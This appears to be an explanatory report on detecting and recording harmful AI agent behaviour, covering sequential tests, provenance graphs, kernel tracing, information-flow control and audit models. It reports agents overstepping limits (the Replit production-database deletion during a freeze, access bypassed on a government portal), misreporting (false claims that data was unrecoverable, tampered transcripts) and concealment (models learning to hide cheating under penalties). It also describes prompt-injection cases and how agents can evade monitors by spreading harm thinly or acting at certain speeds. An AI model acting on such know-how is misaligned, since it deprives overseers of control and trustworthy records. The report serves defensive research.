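A scanner can hide by mixing its guesses with connections to servers it already knows. Suppose this raises its success rate to 75%, against 80% for normal machines. Each attempt now carries very little evidence:

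$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.8} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.2} = -0.0484 + 0.0558 \approx 0.0074$$

Dividing 4.503 by the unrounded value, 0.00738, gives about 610 attempts. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| Scanner's success rate | Average evidence per attempt | Average attempts before the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.832 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 0.382 | 11.8 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 43 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 160 |
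| 75% | 0.0074 | 610 |

When a scanner's success rate is close to the normal rate, halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the number of attempts it can make before the alarm. By the time of the alarm, the scanner with a 75% success rate has made more than 450 successful connections and only about 30 more failed ones than a normal machine would have.

Even 610 is optimistic, because it assumes the operator expected a success rate of 75%. A test still set for scanners that succeed 20% of the time would clear this scanner about 99 times in 100, typically after eight attempts. The published version then stops monitoring any machine it has cleared.

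The same arithmetic applies to an agent. If harmful work raises the share of its commands that fail from 20% to 25%, a monitor of failures needs about 610 commands to detect the change, so a task of 200 commands would finish first. Dividing the work makes detection harder still, because a hundred machines that make six attempts each produce 600 attempts, but no single machine comes near the threshold. Jung and colleagues did not cover such distributed scans, though they suggested combining weak signals from several machines, much as the pooled monitor does for AI accounts. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) later applied a sequential test to how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. This helps detect fast-moving worms, but not harm spread thinly over time.

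### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can make very few mistakes and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. That is 2 in every 100,000. If the detector catches both of those and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it raises three alarms and one of them is false. The general formula is:

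$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When the base rate, the share of records that are hostile, is this low, the false-positive rate matters far more than the recall. Reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are true only from 67% to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers that share from 67% to about 2%.

Axelsson's figures for the office were guesses, but the proportions are easy to apply to agents. Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, 200 of them are harmful, and a monitor catches all 200.

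| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 4 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.5% |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked ordinary tool calls. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because a person usually doesn't have to review each block. If every block paged an engineer, the engineers would soon stop answering. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents seems to stay within this limit, with fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, but a rate that low may also mean that the monitor is letting doubtful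 cases pass.

Scan detection avoids the base-rate problem because scanning is so common. At the larger laboratory, 16,914 outside machines tried at least four addresses in a day, and Jung and colleagues classed 14,103 of them as hostile. Their test had a target false alarm rate of 1%, and 99.8% of the machines it flagged were hostile. At Axelsson's base rate, a 1% false alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in 500 was true.

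Judging histories instead of single events can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the 10 million actions belong to 100,000 sessions, and all 200 harmful ones fall in 20 of those sessions, so that one session in 5,000 is harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 then raises ten false alarms a day instead of 100, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. It can also base each decision on about a hundred actions. But the alarm may come after the damage is done. Axelsson left open how much data a detector should examine before it counts as having missed an attack, and that question is hard to answer for agents that work for days.

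### Tracing causes and effects

The sequential test needs a series of similar events, but many intrusions consist of a few dissimilar ones. For example, an employee opens an attachment, a program appears on the disk, and three weeks later that program uploads a database. Investigators can connect these events with a provenance graph, which records how information moved through a computer.

The raw material is a log of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to read a file, start another program or open a connection. Each process (a running program), file and connection becomes a node in the graph. Each call becomes an arrow between two nodes, with a time and a direction. In this invented example, every line is unremarkable on its own:

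| Time | From | To | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 09:10 | Mail program | invoice file | Saved |
| March 3, 09:12 | Invoice file | Word processor | Opened |
| March 3, 09:13 | Word processor | Script | Started |
| March 3, 09:14 | Script | "updater" file | Saved |
| March 24, 02:00 | "Updater" file | Updater process | Started on a schedule |
| March 24, 02:01 | Customer database | Updater process | Read |
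| March 24, 02:02 | Updater process | Outside server | Uploaded |

An analyst who notices the upload follows the arrows backward from the updater process to the file it came from, then to the script, the word processor, the invoice and the mail program. At each step, the search keeps only events early enough to have contributed. If the word processor opened a second document at 09:20, the search excludes it because the script had already started. The analyst can then go forward from the invoice to find everything else it may have affected, including files that triggered no alarm.

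In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen automated the backward search with a tool called BackTracker. Given one suspicious file or process, it finds the files and processes that could have affected it. They tried it on real attacks against honeypots, computers set up to attract intruders, and in each case it highlighted how the attacker got in.

A graph like this is useful for tracing effects that outlast a session. In OpenAI's package store, it could have linked the agent that altered the cached image to any job that fetched the image, no matter how much later, if the company had kept the logs from both machines and joined them.

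The main difficulty is that the log records what a process read and what it did next, but not whether the first caused the second. To avoid missing a cause, the graph has to include everything a process read earlier as a possible cause of everything it does. If a mail program has opened 2,000 messages since it started, all 2,000 are possible causes of the next file it saves. A chain of two or three such programs can make most of the machine's history look relevant. Researchers call this dependence explosion, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a recurring problem with long-running processes. Analysts can remove redundant arrows or follow the most suspicious ones first, at some risk of missing the real cause.

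### A detector that learns from the graph

BackTracker needs someone to supply the suspicious file, but newer systems search the graph for it. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes one called Orthrus, which trains on a period of harmless activity. Orthrus turns file paths, command lines and network addresses into vectors, combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and learns to predict which kind of system call connects two nodes. When a program's behaviour differs from what the model learned, the prediction error is large. Orthrus flags nodes whose error exceeds the highest one seen in a separate set of harmless data. It then sorts the flagged nodes into two groups, keeps the more suspicious one, and traces causes outward from there to produce a short summary of the attack.

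The team tested Orthrus on six datasets from attacks that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had staged on monitored computers. Orthrus found at least one node of every attack and raised fewer false alarms than five earlier systems. In a careful count, the team found only 41 to 123 attack nodes in each dataset, whereas earlier studies had labelled thousands.

The same researchers then built a much simpler detector, Velox, which ignores the neighbours and judges each call from the names of the two things it connects. It matched Orthrus while using far fewer computing resources. They had not expected names alone to be enough, and wondered whether the DARPA data were too easy.

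### Doubts about the reported accuracy

Some of the high scores in this field come from lenient scoring. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, reran the detector ThreaTrace, which has a precision of 0.938 on one DARPA dataset. Only seven of its 994 alarms, about one in 142, were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marks as part of the attack. Under the usual scoring, any listed node within two steps of an alarm counts as detected, and false alarms within two steps of a listed node are not counted as errors.

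Other scores depend on information that no defender has. Training produces several versions of a model, and the released code for Orthrus and Velox uses the attack labels to pick the version that does best on the test data. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each detector and compared that choice with taking the last version. They measured attack detection precision, which is 1 if the detector ranks part of every attack above all harmless activity and close to 0 if it finds attacks only among many false alarms.

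| Detector and dataset | Version chosen with the attack labels | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 |

If a detector sets its alarm threshold at the highest score among *N* harmless nodes, a new harmless node from the same source will exceed it with probability 1/(*N* + 1). The amount of harmless data therefore determines the false-positive rate, regardless of the rate the operator wants. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, using less harmless data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with no change to the model.

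Guerra and colleagues removed known artefacts from four DARPA datasets, chose models and thresholds without using the test period, and added a deliberately crude competitor that flagged any program name or file path not seen during training. On key measures it matched or beat the learned detectors. A more elaborate model clearly outperformed the other learned detectors only on THEIA, the dataset with the richest descriptions. They also found that several systems could raise an alarm about an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved to support an investigation. Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, re-implemented eight leading systems and judged them not viable for practical deployment.

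These criticisms apply to automatic detection. An analyst who already has a suspicious file can still trace it through the graph, though only as far back as the logs go.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Intruders often go undetected for longer than companies keep logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained jobs as remote IT workers. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM, the logs showing how it got in were gone.

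Victims were the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in 14%, usually because they wanted a ransom. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found and Mandiant investigated, so they leave out those still going on.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, advises companies to treat minor alerts as signs of a larger attack and to keep logs well beyond 90 days. Treating minor alerts this way takes a lot of work if most of them are false.

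### Agents have no settled routine

Anomaly detection assumes that normal behaviour is fairly stable, which is not always true even of people. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five provenance detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services. In the DARPA data, less than a fifth of the log entries were new for over 96% of processes. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20% every entry was new. When harmless activity changed often, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23% with no attack under way. Xiao and colleagues reduced the rate from about 25% to 10%. At Axelsson's base rate, a 10% false-positive rate would still produce about 5,000 false alarms for every true one.

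An agent is likely to be harder to model than an office worker. A coding agent may repair a website in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, using programs it has never run on that machine. A list of familiar program names would flag much of this work but miss the customer deletion, because the agent uses that database program every day. The agent is also a textbook cause of dependence explosion, since one long-running process reads hundreds of files before acting, and the system log can't show which of them influenced the action.

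Developers have an advantage over a network administrator because they know what task each agent received and which session each tool call belongs to. Jung and colleagues had only an internet address that several people might share. A developer could compare an agent with others doing the same job instead of with its own past. That would work best for routine jobs with many examples.

### Thresholds set for human speed

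Snort's limit of five addresses in 60 seconds made sense when a person who contacted that many was probably doing something wrong. An agent that acts every second or two can exceed the limit while gathering material for a report. Raising the limit would prevent those false alarms but let a slower scanner contact more addresses without being detected.

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studies a related fault in monitors whose suspicion scores decay over time. The monitor processed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent and kept a "frustration" score that rose with events such as errors and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raised an alarm after every action where the score was at least 0.7. Modgil replayed the same runs with different pauses between actions.

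| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold, of 20 | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agent took exactly the same actions each time, but the monitor went from raising the alarm almost constantly to never raising it. The reason is easier to see in a simpler monitor from the same study. Each failed action adds 0.15 to that monitor's score, and the score halves every 150 seconds. With a minute between actions, the score keeps 76% of its value from one action to the next. Even if every action fails, it can never rise above 0.15 / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.62, which is below the alarm threshold. With 1.5 seconds between actions, the score keeps 99.3% of its value, and an agent that fails only one action in 20 will cross the threshold after about 150 actions.

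In five live runs with a small model, the median time between actions was 1.53 seconds, which puts the monitor in its constant-alarm range. A later correction limits that finding to the setup Modgil measured. Stronger models in a commercial harness acted more slowly, and their shorter sessions ended before the score built up.

The sequential test for scanners already counts actions instead of seconds, which removes the dependence on speed but does not guarantee a useful monitor. Modgil tried a detector that adds evidence per action. It gave identical results at every speed but typically raised 26 alarms per run. An alarm that sounded only when the score first crossed the threshold, and reset once the score fell below 0.5, sounded at most three times per run. Even so, Modgil found no good match between the alarms and the moments when human reviewers thought somebody should step in, and the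 reviewers barely agreed with each other.

The share of actions that failed in those 20 runs ranged from 9 to 64%, so ordinary variation between tasks would hide a rise from 20 to 25%. Even if a developer could hold the task constant, the monitor would still need the 610 actions. Those would take about ten hours at one action a minute, but 16 minutes at the speed Modgil measured, and at that speed the harm also happens sooner. An agent acting every 1.53 seconds would take nearly 1,200 more actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a severe alert, so where the actions are irreversible it would be safer to pause the agent before investigating.

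## Recording what an agent does to a computer system

The transcript of a coding agent's work contains the request the agent was given but leaves out much of what happened as a result. When the agent runs a script, the transcript records the command and whatever the script printed. If the script also started forty other programs and contacted a server without printing anything, the transcript doesn't show it. A system log lists the programs the agent started and the files it opened, but not the request that led to them.

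In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic gap and describe a tool they built to close it. In their example, a user asks an agent to reorganise some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and adds a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls records that a script ran successfully, and a monitor of the operating system records a shell writing to a file. Both entries are accurate, but neither looks suspicious, because coding agents routinely run scripts and write files.

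### Matching replies to system events

AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent's own software. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these programs attaches to the encryption library the agent uses to communicate with its model, and copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight records only the agent's process and its descendants, to exclude unrelated activity on the machine.

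The tool then uses three clues to work out which model reply led to which event:

| Clue | What counts as a match | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | The process descends from the agent's process | An unrelated program, such as a scheduler, does the work |
| Time | The event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds | The action comes later |
| Arguments | A file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the system call | A script works out the name as it runs |

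Suppose the model replies with a command to build a project, and 0.2 seconds later a child of the agent's process starts that command. Timing, matching text and process ancestry all link the command to the reply. If the build contacts an unfamiliar server 40 seconds later, the time window has closed and the server's address never appeared in the reply, so only ancestry links the connection to the reply. Ancestry is enough to trace the connection to the agent's command, but not to establish that the model intended it.

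AgentSight then instructs a second model to act as a security analyst and read the joined record. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It works separately from the agent, so its report may arrive after the damage is done. It also reads text that an attacker may have planted. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its auto-mode classifier for this reason.

### What the tests establish

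Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% when compiling a project to 4.9% when writing code. The slowdown seems low, though the measurements are imprecise: the 4.9% is a difference of 1.1 seconds, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could produce.

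The evidence on detection is three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. In the second case, the second model detected that an agent was repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the third, six agents worked on one software project, and the tool used 3,153 events to show that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

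One detected attack is very little evidence of a monitor's recall, and the study gives no false-positive rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. Reducing the record to 37 events makes it easier to read, but nobody measured how often the reduction discards something important.

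*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which studies how information moves through agents, counts both missed cases and false alarms. The better of two methods it compares found 37 of 40 cases in which information had indirectly influenced an agent's choice of action. It wrongly flagged one of 140 cases with no such influence, while the other method flagged 94. But the better method also flagged all 14 harmless cases in a group that included sources with overlapping topics. An agent that reads five reports about one company will often produce text resembling all five, even if it used only one.

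### Labels that stay with files

An agent can also leave work for a program that is not its descendant. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised agent that writes a script and tells cron, the Linux scheduler, to run it every hour. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron starts the script, which gives an attacker control of a command line. AgentSight would miss this because cron does not descend from the agent and an hour is far outside the half-second window.

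AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a number and attaches it to whatever the prompt leads to. A process passes its number to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A program that later opens or runs one of those files takes on the file's number, so the attacker's connection carries the number of the original prompt no matter how long cron waits. Without a limit, the numbers would soon spread over most of the machine. This problem, called dependence explosion, also affects provenance graphs. AgentLoupe therefore starts a fresh number at every new prompt and keeps only a link to the old one.

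In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file that later sessions read at startup. The next session ran the planted command in response to an ordinary request, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

On three tasks, AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code by 4.5 to 8.0%, and AgentSight slowed it by 1.7 to 4.5%. The evidence for AgentLoupe's detection again comes from two staged attacks. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured the error rates of its labels, and they leave a direct comparison with AgentSight on such attacks to future work.

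The numbers are also kept in one machine's kernel, so a message that one of OpenAI's agents left in the shared package store would presumably have reached the next agent without its number, unless the store ran the same tool and passed the number on.

### Restricting where data can go

Instead of recording a leak, a system can sometimes make it impossible. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read them. Anything derived from two sources is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are the people allowed to read both:

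$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose the chief executive and the finance director may read both the merger plans and the budget, while the lawyer may read only the merger plans and the head of sales only the budget. A summary of both documents can go only to the chief executive and the finance director. In the scheme that Kolluri and colleagues use, a call that sends data out may proceed if every recipient is permitted to read the data, or if the decision to send it came from trusted data alone. Other consequential calls, such as payments, may proceed only if the decision to make them came from trusted data alone.

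These labels are hard to use with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which part of its input influenced a given sentence of its output. The cautious rule is to treat everything the model writes as untrusted once it has read one untrusted page. Under this rule, an agent that reads its e-mail in the morning could do little without approval for the rest of the day.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by splitting the work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program listing the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. The results go into variables that the planner never reads. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may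 read it, and the system checks that record at every tool call.

If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to a stranger, the instruction reaches only a model that cannot send anything. The page may still affect which of the planned steps run, but it cannot add a new one. This defence works even if nobody notices the attack. However, the planner has to write its program before the page is read. In AgentSight's test, the agent was supposed to follow a project's build instructions, and a planner that could not read them might have been unable to finish the job.

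These guarantees also depend on the labels staying attached when agents hand work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it copied the summary containing it into a message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

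Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that any such system of two or more agents has this weakness if it uses a tool with untrusted output and the agents can freely pass results to each other. They propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's planner reads only the instructions. OpenAI's agents did not have this separation when one accepted "GO" from another as authority to attack.

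### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with 949 attack attempts on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with the separate channels. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the test did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

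On a separate set of 112 tasks with no attacks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without turning on any rules about who may read what. They attribute the failures to the fixed plans and, when the channels were separate, also to the extra limits on what agents can tell each other. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls a task needs, which is a problem for agents that work for days.

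Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, think the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. Earlier studies reported losses of up to 30% on the AgentDojo benchmark, but they let the unprotected agent take any action while the protected one had to finish without human help. In practice, a company would ask a person to approve the unprotected agent's risky actions. They therefore count how many approvals each agent needs. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than an earlier system called FIDES, and at best needed about half as many approvals.

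Prudentia makes fewer requests partly because it can ask the user once whether to trust an e-mail containing ten jobs, instead of asking about each job. A careless answer can then do more harm, because a hidden instruction in a trusted e-mail could trigger any number of actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve the right things, but Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, although fewer requests might make people more careful.

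Information-flow control would not have prevented the customer deletion, because the user was trusted, the login dates came from the company's own database, and nothing went to an unauthorised reader. It also would not recognise that the tip to the Philadelphia police was false, because the labels record where a statement came from, not whether it is true.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

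A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts were false in places, though only on a small scale, and by July 13 the agents had found no way to change existing records. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This may mean OpenAI's monitors used a different record from the one the investigators used.

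Recording in the kernel helps because the agent does not write the record. If a transcript names one command and the machine ran another, the kernel's list of started programs will not match the transcript. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also enforces rules in the kernel, since a compromised agent cannot easily tamper with code running there. Both uses assume that the kernel is sound and the agent has no kernel-level privileges, as *Agent-Warden* (2026), a similar tool, states. An agent that gains control of the kernel can switch the recorder off or give it false entries.

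It cannot rewrite entries that have already left the machine, however. A company can send each entry at once to a second computer that accepts new entries but no changes, and treat an unexpected silence as an alarm. It can also link the entries so that later changes are detectable:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is entry number *i*, and *H* is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Each code depends on the one before, so altering entry 50 changes every later code. An auditor who has stored the latest code somewhere else can detect the change. The method cannot detect an entry that was false when the machine wrote it, or an action the machine never recorded.

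A complete record of an agent's traffic is itself a security risk. AgentSight copies text before encryption, including any passwords and customer data, so the second computer becomes a valuable target for attackers.

### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

Protected records matter partly because an agent that expects an audit may change its behaviour. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. The developer audits a random share of runs and sets the penalty. Frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give agents that still violate the rules more reason to hide it.

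Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is 10. An audit exposes an open violation 80% of the time and a concealed one 20% of the time, and concealment costs the agent 1. One agent gains 1 from a violation and another gains 2. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share of runs audited | Agent that gains 1 | Agent that gains 2 | Chance of catching each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 8% |
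| 20% | Complies | Violates and conceals it | 4% |
| 40% | Complies | Violates and conceals it | 8% |
| 60% | Complies | Complies | No violations |

When the developer raises the audit rate from 10% to 20%, violations fall by half but caught violations fall by three-quarters. Someone who counted only the caught violations would overestimate the improvement.

In this simplified version, an agent complies if the audited share *a* is above a threshold:

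$$a > \frac{1}{S}\,\max_x \frac{g - c(x)}{q(x)}$$

*S* is the penalty, *g* is the gain from a violation, *c*(*x*) is how much of that gain the agent loses by concealing the violation at level *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the chance that an audit still exposes it. For the agent that gains 2, concealment gives (2 − 1) / 0.2 = 5, which is divided by the penalty of 10 to get a threshold of 50%. A penalty of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.5%. A developer can set a penalty that large because it writes the agent's training objective, whereas a court cannot fine people more than they own.

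If the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 1 unit of payoff, *q* is zero and no penalty or number of audits will deter it. The developer then has to protect the evidence, make the agent give up more to conceal a violation, or reduce the gain from one. Credit for stopping reduces the gain. If the agent that gains 2 from a violation could earn 1.2 by reporting that the task is impossible, the violation would gain it only 0.8 more, which is less than the 1 it would give up to erase the evidence.

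Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which runs the developer will check. Beyond a certain point, a larger penalty does not solve this problem, because the agent waits for an unaudited run. Gans and Holden argue that in the July incident the main evidence survived, but the penalty was too small. At worst, the agents expected to lose credit for tasks they could not solve anyway, so they had little reason to stop.

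The model assumes that the agent knows the odds of an audit and weighs them correctly. It also assumes that a penalty in the training objective changes what the agent prefers, which Gans and Holden acknowledge may not be true. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured rate.

Hochberg reaches a related conclusion with a separate model of training. Penalising detected cheating favours concealed over open cheating whenever the benefit of a lower chance of detection outweighs the drawbacks of concealment. Hochberg cites an experiment in which developers penalised a reasoning model each time a monitor caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment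 monitors flag a training run.

Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with a second monitor kept out of training. If the training monitor raises fewer alarms after a penalty but the second monitor does not, the model may have learned to hide its cheating. Kernel records could supply some of this independent evidence, provided that developers do not train on them.

### Where the host's records stop

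Even a perfect record of one machine covers only that machine. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed security standard, notes that the kernel handles connections and writes, not actions such as "send email" or "query database". Kernel rules can block a forbidden address but cannot determine whether a permitted message fits the user's request. Combining the model's text with the system events supplies some of the missing meaning but gives no information about the recipient.

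In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that staff contained the incident within an hour. The traffic was enough to justify stopping the agent, but the institute would have had to check the project's records or ask the maintainer to learn whether the maintainer had believed any of the invented identities.

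Goli also describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal while researching spending on medicines, and opened non-public files. This happened on June 18, 2026, but the agency did not hear of it until September 10, 84 days later. A complete log on the agent's machine could have recorded the time, the address and the files received. Only after someone told the agency to look could it have used those details to search its own records for that minute.

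For the customer deletion, AgentSight might record the user's request, the agent's plan, the start of the database program and a connection to the database server. If it also covered the program's encryption library, the record could include the delete command and the server's reply that 6,200 rows were deleted. The record would still not contain the 410 customers' recent orders, because the agent never queried them and so they never crossed the connection.

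## Checking the state an agent leaves behind

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin's company, then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's service, which lets people create software by describing it in plain language. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

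The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the changes a rollback reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that still existed.

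Lemkin also accused the agent of using fake data to hide bugs, and said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Plausible rows in a table would therefore have proved little unless he compared them with his earlier records.

SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He announced separate databases for development and production, a better rollback feature and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Until then, the freeze had been only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion if he had known what he later learned.

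### Comparing before and after

Researchers who test agents were already checking the database instead of relying on the agent's account. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A simulated customer makes a request, the agent handles it with its tools, and a program checks that the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The agent's replies must also contain certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database is correct, whatever course the conversation takes.

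AppWorld, another benchmark from 2024, has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps. As *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) summarises it, AppWorld's tests inspect the final state both for completion of the task and for unintended changes. A general form of the rule is:

$$R \subseteq D \subseteq A$$

*D* is the set of differences between the database before and after the run, *R* is the set of changes the task requires, and *A* is the set of changes it allows. *D* must include every change in *R* and no change outside *A*. τ-bench is the strict case, where *R* and *A* are the same.

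Suppose customer 4117 asks an agent to refund a $40 kettle. The agent makes the refund, but while confirming her postal address, it saves the address under customer number 4171. It then correctly tells her that $40 is on its way to her card.

| Record | Before | After | Required? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the order | Delivered | Refunded | Yes | Yes |
| Refund to customer 4117 | None | $40 | Yes | Yes |
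| Time of last change to the order | May 3 | June 10 | No | Yes |
| Address of customer 4171 | 12 Mill Lane | 9 Harbour Street | No | No |

This run passes both a check of the reply and a test that only looks for the refund. The rule against all other changes catches the overwritten address, even if nobody thought about addresses when writing it. The faulty command is also in the transcript, but a reader would have to notice two swapped digits. Otherwise, the error may go unnoticed until a parcel for customer 4171 goes to the wrong house.

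### Where transcript judges and the state disagree

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools, in which the user or a simulated colleague sometimes wanted something harmful. After each run, a script written for that task checked the files, databases and websites for specific harms, and GPT-4.1 judged the transcript.

In 5.7 to 15% of tasks, depending on the model, the judge called a run safe although the script had found harm. In many of these cases, the judge missed a small but unsafe action involving security settings or credentials. The opposite disagreement was probably more common. Among runs in which o3-mini reached the risky part of the task, the judge called 73% unsafe and the scripts only 32%. The judge also counts failed attempts and harmful messages, which may leave nothing for a script to find.

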